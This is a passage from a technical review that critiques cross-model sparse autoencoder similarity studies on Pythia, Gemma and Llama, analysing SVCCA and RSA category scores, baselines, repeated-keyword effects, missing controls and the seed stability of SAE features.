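Lan and colleagues present the Pythia layers as one example from a grid of 55 layer pairs, and they describe the Gemma layers as a pair where most categories score very high. The printed values are therefore closer to the method's best results than to its typical ones. Their heat maps cover the other pairs. In both model families, the highest category scores come from comparing middle layers with middle layers, whether measured by SVCCA or RSA. They suggest that early layers have too little content to share and that late layers are too specific or complex. They also note that other researchers find steering vectors most effective in middle layers. This is consistent with the heat maps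 but is only circumstantial evidence of similarity, because a steering vector can work well in two models that arrange their features differently.

Lan and colleagues report that category scores are far lower when the matching rule lets several features of one model share a partner in the other, but they give no figures. Their explanation is that a few bad matches lower the score more in a small set.

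### Where SVCCA and RSA disagree

Countries have the second-highest SVCCA score in Pythia and nearly the lowest RSA score. If each SVCCA score compares only one line per model, as the baselines suggested, comparing it with the RSA score gives some idea of how much of a category lies along that line.

Suppose the features of a category really did lie on a single line. The distance between two features would then be the difference between their positions on it, and RSA would come to roughly the square of the SVCCA score, or slightly less. (For two normally distributed variables with correlation $\rho$, the squared differences between pairs of observations correlate at $\rho^2$.)

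| Category in Pythia | SVCCA squared | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Countries | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Time | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Nature | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| People and roles | 0.25 | 0.18 |

For countries, calendar and time, RSA is far below the square. The distances in these categories must come mostly from directions other than the leading one, and the two Pythia models agree very little in those directions. The rank correlation over the 496 pairs of country features is 0.10, so which countries are close together in one model barely predicts which are close in the other. This correlation is statistically significant (p = 0.03) but too weak to show that the models arrange countries in the same way.

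Noise may explain part of the shortfall. Most feature directions in a space of 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so most distances are nearly equal and small random differences determine their order. This would lower RSA scores most in the large categories, which contain many pairs of only loosely related words. Noise can't raise a score, though, so it doesn't explain the 0.46 for emotions or the 0.76 for month names.

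### Several features for one word

The keyword lists show how many features are candidates for each word. Lan and colleagues asked GPT-4 for single-token words related to each concept, then removed ambiguous ones by hand.

| Category | Keywords listed | Pythia features | Features per listed keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 35 | 126 | 3.6 |
| Time | 83 | 228 | 2.7 |
| Month names | 12 | 32 | 2.7 |
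| Countries | 19 | 32 | 1.7 |
| People and roles | 27 | 31 | 1.1 |
| Nature | 46 | 46 | 1.0 |
| Emotions | 49 | 24 | 0.5 |

The last column understates the repetition, because most keywords in a list match none of the features in the comparison. For emotions, Lan and colleagues give the full count for the 13 words that have features, out of 49 listed:

| Keyword | Features in Pythia-70M | Features in Pythia-160M |
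|---|---|---|
| free | 4 | 5 |
| pain | 4 | 4 |
| smile | 3 | 2 |
| love | 2 | 3 |
| hate | 2 | 2 |
| calm | 2 | 2 |
| sad | 2 | 1 |
| kind, shy, doubt, trust, peace, joy | 1 each | 1 each |

Fear, rage, guilt and grief are on the keyword list but have no feature in the comparison, so the score of 0.83 can't show whether the two models place joy far from grief. Some of the remaining words are not plainly emotional. Of these, "free" has the most features in Pythia-160M, and in web text it often refers to price or liberty. "Kind" is often part of "kind of". The hand filter left similar cases in other lists, such as "second" and "fall" under calendar, and "branch" and "field" under nature.

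The two models' counts differ by one for four of the words. Each model's counts add up to 25 for 24 features, so only one feature per model can be counted under two words. At least one of the 24 pairs must therefore join features that share no emotion keyword.

Repetition can produce a high score even when the models share no arrangement of the category. Imagine a model in which all features for a word have the same direction and the directions for different words are perpendicular. Such a model has no arrangement of emotions at all, because every word is equally far from every other. Now take two models like this, both with roughly the word counts of Pythia-70M. A group of identical features adds variance along its own direction in proportion to its size, so the largest groups determine the leading line. Here the largest are "free" and "pain", with four features each. After centring, the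 leading line runs from one to the other:

$$\text{free} = +1, \qquad \text{pain} = -1, \qquad \text{all other words} = 0 .$$

Both models have this line, so the one-component score is 1. Shuffling the features individually breaks up the groups, which lowers the average score to about 0.16. A researcher would then report a p-value of 0.00, even though the two models match only in which features belong to the same word.

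Real features for one word are not identical, so the effect will be weaker, by an amount that depends on the cosine between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). If features for the same word have a cosine of 0.5 and directions are otherwise random, first-order perturbation theory gives an expected score of roughly 0.8 for models with 512 and 768 dimensions. With a cosine of 0.3, the expected score is still about 0.7. Lan and colleagues don't report the cosines. Unless they are small, repetition alone could account for most of the 0.83.

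RSA is less vulnerable here. If a fraction $p$ of all feature pairs consists of features for the same word, and both models place those pairs closest together but agree on nothing else, the expected rank correlation is

$$3p(1-p).$$

The 24 emotion features form 276 pairs, of which about 19 share a word, so $p \approx 0.07$. If the two Pythia models agreed only on word groups, the RSA would be about 0.19. The reported value is 0.46, so they must agree on something more. For emotions, the lower of the two scores is the better evidence of shared structure.

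The month category has 32 features for 12 names. If the features were spread evenly across the names, repetition would produce a score of only about 0.16, far below the reported 0.76. Ambiguous words could account for the rest. "May" is also a common verb, "march" is a verb and a noun, and Lan and colleagues aimed for keywords that work regardless of case. If the search ignored case, some of the 32 features may have nothing to do with months. Suppose 23 were for months and nine for the other meanings. If both models merely placed the 23 month features closer to one another than to anything else, the same formula, with $p$ near one half, would give 0.75. Listing the top tokens of the 32 features would show whether this happened.

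Lan and colleagues report that only a few keywords had more than one feature in the layer pairs they checked, and they conclude that over-representation of a keyword does not explain the high similarity. They are right that no single keyword dominates the emotions, since the most frequent ones each account for 4 of the 25 occurrences in Pythia-70M. But repetition can have an effect without a dominant keyword, as the example with two groups of four shows, and 19 of the 25 occurrences belong to words with at least two features. Lan and colleagues also say that they have not analysed this thoroughly because there are so many feature pairs, and they caution that a feature's top tokens are only one indication of what it does.

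Lan and colleagues' second significance test doesn't address repetition either. It compares each category with randomly chosen feature sets of the same size, and they report that every category passes at every layer. But a random set of 24 features from a dictionary of 32,768 will rarely include four features for the same word, so it lacks the repeated features that might be producing the score.

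A shuffle within each keyword would be a direct test:

1. Sort the feature pairs by keyword.
2. Reassign partners at random within each keyword, so that a "pain" feature of Pythia-70M receives some "pain" feature of Pythia-160M, but never a "smile" feature.
3. Recompute the score, and repeat this many times.

There are about 55,000 such arrangements for the emotions, more than enough for a null distribution. If their average score stays near 0.83, the score depends only on which word each feature belongs to. If the average falls well below that, the models also share distinctions among the features for a single word, which would be a more interesting finding than the original score.

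A high average score could mean that the two models arrange the words alike, or only that features for the same word group together in both. To distinguish these, the analyst can replace each word's features with their mean direction, which leaves 13 rows for the emotions, and then run the ordinary shuffle test. In the artificial example, the score would drop to about 0.23, the chance level for 13 rows. Two models that arrange the words alike would keep a high score, but with so few rows it would have to exceed about 0.55 to be significant.

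Lan and colleagues suggest running the method on groups of unrelated keywords as a further control in future work. This would also be a good check on repetition, because if arbitrary words with several features each scored as high as the emotions, the category would have contributed nothing to the score.

### Gemma 2 at two sizes

In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which belong to the same family but differ about fourfold in size. To build the keyword list for each concept, they had GPT-4o write three separate lists, kept the words that appeared in all three, and removed any with more than one clear meaning. They then used WordNet, a lexical database of English, to add hyponyms of the remaining words, which are more specific terms, such as "oak" for "tree".

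Requiring three lists to agree makes the selection less dependent on one run of the language model. Adding hyponyms after the check for ambiguity partly undoes this. The hyponyms could also change what a category score means, because a list with many kinds of tree makes it easy for the models to separate trees from everything else.

For single categories, Son and colleagues compare layers 6, 10, 14 and 17 of the 2B model with six layers of the 9B model. The middle layers again score highest. For layer 6 of the 2B model, SVCCA scores peak near 0.40, at layers 10 to 19 of the 9B model. For layer 10 of the 2B model, several categories exceed 0.60. RSA scores are much lower, peaking near 0.17 for layer 6 and at about 0.30 for layer 14, where biology scores highest. Scores are close to zero at the outermost layers of the 9B model, and the RSA score for people and roles is slightly negative between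 layer 6 of the 2B model and layer 2 of the 9B model.

The middle-layer pattern also appears in a larger model and with a second way of choosing keywords, though this is only a modest extension within one model family. Son and colleagues give no feature counts, so the individual scores are hard to interpret. In the comparison from layer 10, the RSA score for month names reaches only about 0.25, a third of the 0.76 for Pythia, which is another reason to doubt that the Pythia score reflects a general agreement about months.

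Son and colleagues also try two ways of combining categories. A merged category contains all the keywords from two lists, such as all emotion words and all time words. Each entry in a phrase category joins a word from one list to a word from the other, as in "happy child". The last column of the table is an estimate calculated from the baseline with the one-component formula in the previous section.

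| Combination | Layers, 2B and 9B | Paired score | Shuffled baseline | Printed p | Features implied by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion and time, merged | 10 and 10 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.0 | about 40 |
| Nature and people, merged | 10 and 10 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.0 | about 20 |
| Country and people, merged | 10 and 19 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.02 | about 40 |
| Emotion and time, phrases | 6 and 2 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.0 | about 1,600 |
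| Emotion and time, phrases | 6 and 10 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.0 | about 1,600 |

The implied counts for merged categories are surprisingly small. Lan and colleagues found 228 time features alone in their Gemma comparison, and a merged category cannot have fewer features than any of the categories it combines. Either Son and colleagues' comparison includes far fewer features, or their code keeps more than one component, which would raise the baseline for a given number of features.

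### Why one merged category scores near zero

Son and colleagues attribute the scores for merged categories to how compatible the categories are. In their view, nature and people go together, so both models represent the combination similarly. Country and people score 0.03 when merged, perhaps because models are unlikely to group these incompatible categories during training.

The numbers in that row are inconsistent. The score of 0.03 is below 0.13, the average for randomly paired features. The p-value is the share of random pairings that score at least as high as the real one, so with this baseline it should be about 0.85, not 0.02. Counting the pairings that score at least as low would give about 0.15, which doesn't match either. A p-value of 0.02 would go with a score of about 0.38, so if the p-value is correct, the score isn't low. Either at least one of the three numbers is wrong, or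 they come from different calculations.

Even if 0.03 is correct, the comparison changes both the categories and the layers. The two high scores come from layer 10 of both models, while the low one pairs layer 10 with layer 19. The choice of layer may not explain the low score, because single categories tend to score well at layer 19, and Son and colleagues say that the scores for country and people are low on average across layers. Still, separating the effect of the layers from that of the categories would require a table with all three combinations at the same layers.

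A high score for a merged set may reflect only the difference between its categories. If a set consists of 20 emotion features and 20 time features, the line of greatest spread may run from the emotion words to the time words. Any two models that separate the two categories would then get a high one-component score, even if they arrange the words within each category very differently. The analyst could rule this out by subtracting each category's mean direction before computing the score, but Son and colleagues don't mention doing so.

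The low score is less informative for the same reason. Both Gemma 2 models presumably distinguish countries from people, but if that contrast ranks first in one model and second in the other, the score can fall near zero, as it did for the stretched rectangle. Reporting a second component would show whether it contains the missing contrast.

The explanation from training is hard to test because Son and colleagues have no independent criterion for which categories belong together. They call emotion and time a reasonable pair when they merge the two lists, but they list the same pair as bad in the caption to the phrase results. Elsewhere they say the models were unlikely to have seen calendar and emotions combined. It also isn't clear why country and people should be the odd pair, since news text often mentions a country together with its king or football coach.

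### Phrases and the size of the phrase set

In early layers, emotion-and-time phrases score much higher than emotions or time alone. At layer 6 of the smaller model, the phrases reach 0.53, while single categories peak near 0.40. Son and colleagues infer from this difference that early layers represent multi-token units instead of single tokens, which is their most ambitious claim.

The inference is doubtful because the two sets of features probably differ greatly in size. A baseline of 0.02 implies about 1,600 features, or between 1,000 and 2,800 allowing for rounding, and more if the code keeps more than one component. The merged category of emotion and time has an implied count of about 40. The set of features for phrases such as "happy morning" should be smaller than the set of all features for either word, but it appears to be about forty times larger.

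Son and colleagues don't explain how they match a feature to a phrase when its activity is recorded one token at a time. The search may have included a large part of the dictionary. Their baselines for the full space, meaning all paired features whatever their category, are also mostly below 0.02, which fits this reading. The phrase scores would then be roughly the ordinary full-space scores for those layers, and the gap between phrases and single categories would reflect how broad the selection was. Reporting the number of features, or scoring a random set of the same size at the same layers, would show whether phrases add anything. Son and colleagues call the phrase results preliminary because limited computing resources restricted them to one combination.

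A brief search in October 2026 found no later run that restricts the score to a category. The closest work it found is *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025), which takes emotion features from SAEs for two model families, at about a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth. The paper finds that these features can predict how people perceive emotion in several languages and can steer the emotional tone of a model's output. This is evidence that each model partly matches human judgement, but it doesn't replace a direct comparison between models, because two models could both do so and still arrange the emotions differently.

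## How category scores differ from full-space scores

Two models can score near 1 on all their paired features together and near 0 within every category. Suppose that each model arranges its features along a single axis, with emotion features around +10 and country features around −10. Within each category the positions have a standard deviation of 1, and a feature's deviation in one model is unrelated to its deviation in the other. Over all the features, the gap between the categories contributes a variance of 100 and the spread inside them contributes 1. The models agree only about the gap, so the correlation is

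$$\frac{100}{100+1} \approx 0.99 .$$

Within the emotions alone the correlation is 0, and the same is true of the countries. In general, if a share $s$ of the variance lies between categories in both models, then

$$\rho_{\text{full}} = s\,\rho_{\text{between}} + (1-s)\,\rho_{\text{within}} ,$$

where $\rho_{\text{between}}$ compares the centres of the categories and $\rho_{\text{within}}$ compares the members' positions relative to those centres.

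Category scores can also be high when the full-space score is low. Suppose model X places emotions and countries around +10, and people and months around −10, while model Y places emotions and people around +10, and countries and months around −10. The category centres are then uncorrelated between the models. If each member has the same position relative to its category's centre in both models, every category scores 1, but the full-space correlation is 1/101, or about 0.01.

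RSA has the same weakness in a milder form. In the example with two categories, about half of all feature pairs lie within a category, and both models place those pairs closest together. The formula $3p(1-p)$ from the discussion of repeated words, with $p$ as the share of pairs within a category, gives a full-space RSA of about 0.75, even though RSA within each category is 0. With 14 equally large categories and no other agreement between the models, the full-space RSA would be about 0.20.

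Real features have hundreds of dimensions, which makes the two scores even less dependent on each other. If the published scores use one component, as the baselines suggest, each score compares only the two models' leading lines for the features it covers, and the leading line of the emotion features may be perpendicular to that of the full space. A full-space score therefore mostly reflects whether two models separate the same broad groups, while a category score reflects how they arrange the members of one group. The broad groups need not be categories of meaning and could simply be features for whole words and features for word endings. A list of the features at each end of the full space's leading line would show which groups it separates.

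### Results for Gemma, Llama and Pythia

The highest full-space scores between different models come from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Models | Layers | SVCCA | Shuffled baseline | RSA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 14 and 19 | 0.73 | 0.005 to 0.034 over all layer pairs | at most 0.22 | Son and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 11 and 21 | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.195 | Lan and colleagues |
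| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, one-to-one pairs | 2 and 3 | 0.35 | not tabulated | not tabulated | Lan and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 0.30 | not given | not given | Lan and colleagues |
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, many-to-one pairs | 2 and 3 | 0.03 | not tabulated | not tabulated | Lan and colleagues |

The two Gemma results agree well, even though the papers form one-to-one pairs differently. Lan and colleagues find each feature's best partner, then discard the pairs in which several features share a partner. Son and colleagues repeatedly match the most strongly correlated pair among the remaining features, so a feature whose best partner is already matched gets the best one still available. Son and colleagues' scores are between 0.64 and 0.71 across a range of middle layers and about 0.35 in early layers.

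The Llama score comes from a single late layer and only 10,000 tokens, so it does not show that the Llama models are less alike than the Gemma models. Lan and colleagues describe it as comparable to their scores for later layers in Gemma and Pythia, and in both of those families the middle layers score highest. For Pythia, the highest scores come from comparing layers 1 to 3 of the smaller model with layers 4 to 7 of the larger one. Layer 0 is never significantly similar to any layer of the other model.

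We would expect an RSA of 0.195 with an SVCCA of 0.70 if the Gemma models shared broad groups and little else. The example with 14 groups gives almost the same RSA. Agreement on groups alone could therefore produce the score, but so could many other arrangements, so it doesn't prove that the models agree only on groups.

### How many pairs the full space contains

The "full space" is a small part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues drop pairs with an activation correlation below 0.1, "non-concept features" (those with whitespace, padding or common punctuation among their top five tokens), and many-to-one pairs. The counts for the layer pairs in their category tables are as follows.

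| Layer pair | Features in each SAE | Pairs left without non-concept features | One-to-one pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M layer 3, Pythia-160M layer 5 | 32,768 | 8,170 | 4,796 (15%) |
| Gemma-1-2B layer 12, Gemma-2-2B layer 14 | 16,384 | 4,214 | 3,553 (22%) |

The paper reports that 10% to 30% of the pairs survive, and typically 20%. Its own counts for Pythia are somewhat lower, at 6% to 23% with an average of 13%. For Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, the range is 8% to 28%, with an average of 18%. In the Llama comparison, 7% of the pairs survive.

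Removing the punctuation features makes sense because activity on a "!" may reflect the text before it. A feature active on the "!" in "I am BOB!" could represent names, while one active on the "!" in "that cat ate!" could represent food, and activation correlation might pair them anyway. But the filter also raises the scores considerably, and Lan and colleagues give that as a reason for using it. They hypothesize that whole feature spaces differ while some subspaces are very similar. The full-space score can't be used to test whether whole spaces differ, because the filter has already removed the features most likely to differ.

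Most of the surviving pairs belong to none of the tabulated categories. The time, nature, country, people, emotion and month features would make up only 8% of the 4,796 Pythia pairs even if no feature were counted twice. Calendar features are already included in the time features. The full-space score therefore mainly measures features outside these categories.

### Shared partners and the score of 0.03

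In Pythia, removing many-to-one pairs raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35 and cut the number of pairs from 7,788 to 3,152. Lan and colleagues suggest that many-to-one matching adds noise because it collapses a region of one space, such as a ball, into a single point of the other.

The example with two categories suggests how this might happen. If 500 features of Pythia-70M share one partner, the matrix for Pythia-160M contains 500 identical rows. These rows form a tight group, and the line of greatest spread may run from this group to all the other features. In Pythia-70M the 500 features may be scattered, so that its line of greatest spread is unrelated to them. The matching would then have created a category that only one of the models separates. It would be easy to check the matched pairs to see whether any partner was shared that often.

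The effect is small elsewhere. When Son and colleagues allow shared partners, their highest score falls only from 0.73 to 0.69. For Pythia, the one-to-one scores are slightly higher at most layer pairs and slightly lower at a few.

Statistical significance doesn't help detect such a failure. With 7,788 pairs, any correlation above about 0.022 has a p-value below 0.05, so even a correlation of 0.03 would be significant. Nearly all the full-space p-values that Lan and colleagues report lie between 0.00 and 0.01, but we can learn little from them about how similar the models are.

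### High activation correlation with a low SVCCA score

Features that are active on the same text often don't have similarly arranged directions. Lan and colleagues note that a set of pairs with a mean activation correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA score of 0.03. In their Llama comparison, the mean activation correlation is 0.66 and the SVCCA score is 0.30.

Gemma shows the same mismatch across layers. Before filtering, the highest mean activation correlation that Son and colleagues find is 0.70, between layer 22 of the 2B model and layer 39 of the 9B model. But the SVCCA scores for layer 39 average 0.37, about half of the maximum. Layers 2 and 6 of both models also have some of the highest activation correlations, but early layers have some of the lowest SVCCA scores.

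Part of the explanation is that a feature's activity and its direction are different properties. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists four things an analyst can compare: decoder directions, activation patterns, effects on the model's output and descriptions in plain language. It notes that two features can match on one of these and differ on another, and that one dictionary may split a feature that another keeps whole. For instance, one model might have a single feature for "pain" while the other has separate features for physical pain and grief. The single feature will correlate well with whichever of the two is more common in the text, but its direction also has to represent the other.

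Chance matches may also account for some of it. The Pythia-70M SAEs allow 16 active features per token, and Lan and colleagues match features on 30,000 tokens of web text. With 32,768 features, each is active on about 15 tokens on average, and many must be active on fewer. Two features that happen to be active on the same two tokens and nowhere else will correlate strongly, and each feature has thousands of candidates for such a match. However, Lan and colleagues obtained a similar pattern of scores with 90,000 tokens, apart from an outlier at layer 3, and with another dataset in place of the web text. Rare features therefore probably don't explain the overall pattern, though they may make some individual pairs unreliable.

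A low SVCCA score may also mean that the pairs are right but the models arrange them differently, which would be a real finding about the models. Distinguishing this from bad matching requires checking the pairs themselves, for example by testing whether a feature and its partner have similar effects on the output.

### Category and full-space scores at the same layers

Showing that categories are more alike than the full space requires comparing the two scores at the same pair of layers. For the layers in their category tables, Lan and colleagues give full-space scores only in heat maps, and they do not compare the two kinds of score in the text. They do say that the Pythia layer pair is in the block of highest scores and that later layers score near 0.3, so the full-space score for that pair should be above 0.3.

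The size of the margin matters because the category scores are imprecise. If we treat each score as a single correlation on independent features, we get these 95% intervals for Pythia.

| Category | Paired score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.64 to 0.92 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.74 |
| Time | 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.69 |
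| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.73 |

If the full-space score at these layers were 0.4, four of the six categories would clearly exceed it. If it were 0.6, only emotions would, and the emotion interval is too narrow because several features share a word. If it were 0.7, the level Gemma 2 reaches, no category would clearly exceed it.

For Gemma 2, single categories show no clear advantage over the full space. Several categories score above 0.60 from layer 10 of the 2B model, but so do the full-space scores that Son and colleagues report for middle layers. From layer 6, the highest category score is about 0.40, which is close to the full-space scores for early layers. The merged set of emotion and time scores 0.62, which is no better, although a merged set should benefit from any contrast between its two categories. Its baseline implies about 40 features, which gives the score an interval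 from 0.38 to 0.78. This interval contains the full range of full-space scores for middle layers.

Even a comparison at the same layers would not be quite fair, because the leading line is harder to locate with few features. Suppose two models share one axis, and each feature has the same position on it in both models. The axis accounts for 1% of the variance in each model, and the rest is unrelated noise. For the dimensions of the two Pythia models, a standard approximation from random matrix theory gives the following one-component scores for randomly chosen pairs.

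| Number of feature pairs | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 24 | about 0.3 |
| 46 | about 0.55 |
| 228 | about 0.80 |
| 4,796 | about 0.86 |

Every row has the same shared structure. With 4,796 pairs, the common axis stands out from the noise, but with only 24, the direction of greatest spread is mostly due to chance. A category of 24 features could therefore score well below the full space even if the models are just as similar within it. If it matched the full-space score, its shared structure would be more concentrated than that of a typical set of its size. Its score should therefore be compared with those of other sets of 24 pairs.

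### What the test against random sets shows

Lan and colleagues conclude that, for many categories, semantic subspaces are more similar across models than non-semantic ones. They base this on a comparison with random feature sets, which they call Test 2 and which every category passes. The random sets are the right size, but the test is weak because of how it pairs their features.

For the emotions, the test draws 24 features at random from each model and then matches the two sets by activation correlation. The matching looks only inside the sets, so a feature can receive its true partner only if the other draw happens to include it. Take the 4,796 surviving pairs as the true ones. If the draws come from the whole dictionaries, the expected number of true pairs in them is

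$$4{,}796 \times \left(\frac{24}{32{,}768}\right)^2 \approx 0.003 .$$

About one random draw in 400 contains one true pair, and the rest contain none. For time, which has 228 features, a draw contains 0.23 true pairs on average. The paper does not say whether the draws come from whole dictionaries. If they come only from the surviving features, the averages rise to 0.12 true pairs out of 24 and 11 out of 228, so the great majority of features still get the wrong partner.

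In the emotion sets, by contrast, both models have features for "pain" and "smile", and selecting by keyword puts those features into both sets, so the matching can pair them. Test 2 therefore compares well-matched features that share a category with badly matched features that don't. A category could pass because of its meaning or only because its features are better matched. The other test, which shuffles the partners within a category, has the same limitation because it also compares correct pairs with incorrect ones.

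### The missing control

Lan and colleagues name the experiment that would separate these explanations and leave it to future work. It compares the category with equally many correlated pairs, matched over the entire space and chosen without regard to meaning. For the Pythia emotions, the procedure would be:

1. Take the 4,796 one-to-one pairs for the two layers, and keep every feature with its partner.
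2. Draw 24 of these pairs at random, with about the same activation correlations as the emotion pairs.
3. Compute SVCCA and RSA for the 24 pairs.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often a random set scores at least as high as the emotions.

The second step matters because the survivors include anything with a correlation above 0.1. If emotion pairs correlate at 0.8 and typical survivors at 0.4, an ordinary random draw would again confuse meaning with the quality of the match. (The paper says that high p-values in this test would support the importance of meaning. Under the usual definition, low ones would, so this is probably a slip.)

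If the random sets score about as high as the emotions, the emotion score would be typical for 24 well-matched pairs. It would still be evidence that the models share structure, but that structure would belong to matched features in general. Category scores and full-space scores both peak in the middle layers, which fits this outcome. This is weak evidence, however, because the middle layers might also be where models arrange categories most alike.

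If the emotion features score well above the random sets, something about the category raises the score, but it may not be meaning. Repeated words could explain both this gap and the original score, so the analyst would also need to draw sets of features for arbitrary words, matching the number of features per word in the emotion set. The result would support the claim about semantic subspaces only if the emotion features scored higher than these matched sets too.

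The random sets could also score higher than the category. This would happen if the models separated broad groups in similar ways but arranged the members of each group differently, as in the example with emotions at +10 and countries at −10. A random set contains features from many groups, so it keeps the shared contrasts between groups, which a single category lacks. Such a result would be direct evidence against the claim, and a reason not to use a map fitted to the full space to transfer a tool for one emotion.

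The answer may well differ by category. In the Gemma comparison, the people and roles category scores more than twice as high as the nature category at the same layers, and random sets could easily score between them. Checking this requires only the matched pairs from the original comparison, with no new SAEs or activations.

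## Whether retrained dictionaries give the same directions

A similarity score between two models also depends on their SAEs. SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed, and different seeds can produce different dictionaries. If two SAEs of Pythia-70M with different seeds arrange their emotion features differently, a low score between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M need not mean that the models differ. Researchers can find out how much the SAEs contribute by comparing SAEs of the same model trained with different seeds.

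Lan and colleagues made several such comparisons, but only for the full space of paired features. They report no same-model score for emotions, countries or any other single category.

### Same-model controls

| Models | Difference between the SAEs | Full-space SVCCA |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, same layer | none (the same SAE twice) | 0.99 to 1 |
| Pythia-70M, same layer | seed | 0.376 on average |
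| One-layer TinyStories model | seed | 0.73 before filtering, 0.94 after |
| Pythia-70M | training text, amount of text, active features per token | some similarity at layers 1, 3 and 5, almost none at 2 and 4 |
| Pythia-70M | number of features | no clear trend |
| Pythia-70M and a copy with random weights | same training, different model weights | very low |

Comparing an SAE with itself shows that the matching step finds a feature's partner when an exact copy exists, and that the measures then give the top score. It doesn't show how well the matching works when the partner is only similar, which is the usual case between models.

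Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 100 million tokens for the seed comparison on Pythia-70M. Scores averaged 0.376, but they were high at the first layer and low or near zero at later ones. They attribute the low scores to the short training, since the published Pythia SAEs in their main comparison were trained on 8.2 billion tokens. The short-trained SAEs look adequate by the usual standards and account for 70% to 82% of the variance in the activations, but only 2% to 4% of feature pairs survive the filters. In the main comparison, 24 of 4,796 surviving pairs were emotion features. At that rate, the short-trained SAEs would leave between three and seven emotion pairs, too few for a category score.

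The TinyStories model has a single layer and was trained on simple children's stories. Removing the features for full stops and padding raised the score from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing the features for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73, so the rise depends on which features are removed, not just on how many. Both SAEs describe the same activation space, so Lan and colleagues could also pair features by the cosine between their directions. The average cosine was 0.9 and the SVCCA score was 0.92, so in this small model matching features by activity works about as well as matching them by direction.

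The comparison of training texts can't isolate the effect of the text. One SAE was trained on 100 million tokens of RedPajama with 32 active features per token, and the other on 8.2 billion tokens of the Pile with 16. A cleaner comparison, using 100 million tokens each of RedPajama and OpenWebText, also showed a mixture of similar and dissimilar layers. But changing only the seed lowers the same-layer average to 0.376, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the text. The comparison of widths has the same problem.

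*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* had shown that SAEs find interpretable-looking features even in a model that has learned nothing, so similar scores between models might come from the text alone. As a control, Lan and colleagues randomised every part of Pythia-70M except the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and compared its SAEs with those of the normal model. SVCCA and RSA were both very low, and about 1% of pairs survived.

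This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that the text produces the same arrangement in every model. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because SAEs with this little training keep few pairs anyway. It also doesn't include a comparison of two random models. If SAEs of a random Pythia-70M and a random Pythia-160M scored high against each other, text and architecture could explain much of the similarity between the trained models.

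The quality of the SAEs may affect similarity scores more than a real difference between models does. Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version have different weights, but their published SAEs score 0.84 on SVCCA and 0.25 on RSA. That SVCCA score is more than twice the average for SAEs trained with two different seeds on the same Pythia model.

### How many features recur

Later studies count how many individual features reappear when only the seed changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

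In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated each feature's probability of reappearing. They call a feature stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it has one in at most 5%. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used three seeds on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the layer used for Pythia in the category table. Both studies compare only decoder directions, with the same threshold of 0.7. Most of the SAEs are TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ most active features at each token.

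| Study | Model and SAE | A feature counts if it reappears in | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, TopK, 32,768 features | the other run | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 features | the other run | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, TopK with $k=64$, 16,384 features | at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, ReLU, 16,384 features | at least 95% of other runs | 76% to 81% |
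| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, TopK with $k=64$, 8,192 features | both other runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, TopK with $k=256$, 8,192 features | both other runs | 3% |

How often features recur after retraining depends heavily on the type of SAE. The TinyStories SAEs, which scored 0.94, were of the stable ReLU type, while the published Pythia SAEs behind the category scores are TopK, so the TinyStories result probably overestimates their stability. The Pythia SAEs have a small $k$, with only 16 active features per token, and all three studies found that TopK features recur more often when $k$ is smaller. But they also have 32,768 features each, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less.

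Longer training makes more features stable across runs. In the Pythia-70M SAEs with $k=64$, Lim and colleagues classified 15% of features as stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion, not counting features that matched in only one of the other runs. This supports the explanation that short training lowered the score of 0.376. But Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens and found that the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

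Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For a TopK variant on Gemma-2-2B, 2%, 17% and 29% of features, respectively, met the strict criterion of Paulo and Belrose. On Pythia-160M, the shares were 2%, 8% and 15%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these token counts, so low reconstruction error does not guarantee that an SAE has found reproducible features.

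Even these shares may be too high for independent runs. Ghosh and colleagues give three matched pairs as examples, and in two of them the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from unrelated weights, so the runs probably shared a seed.

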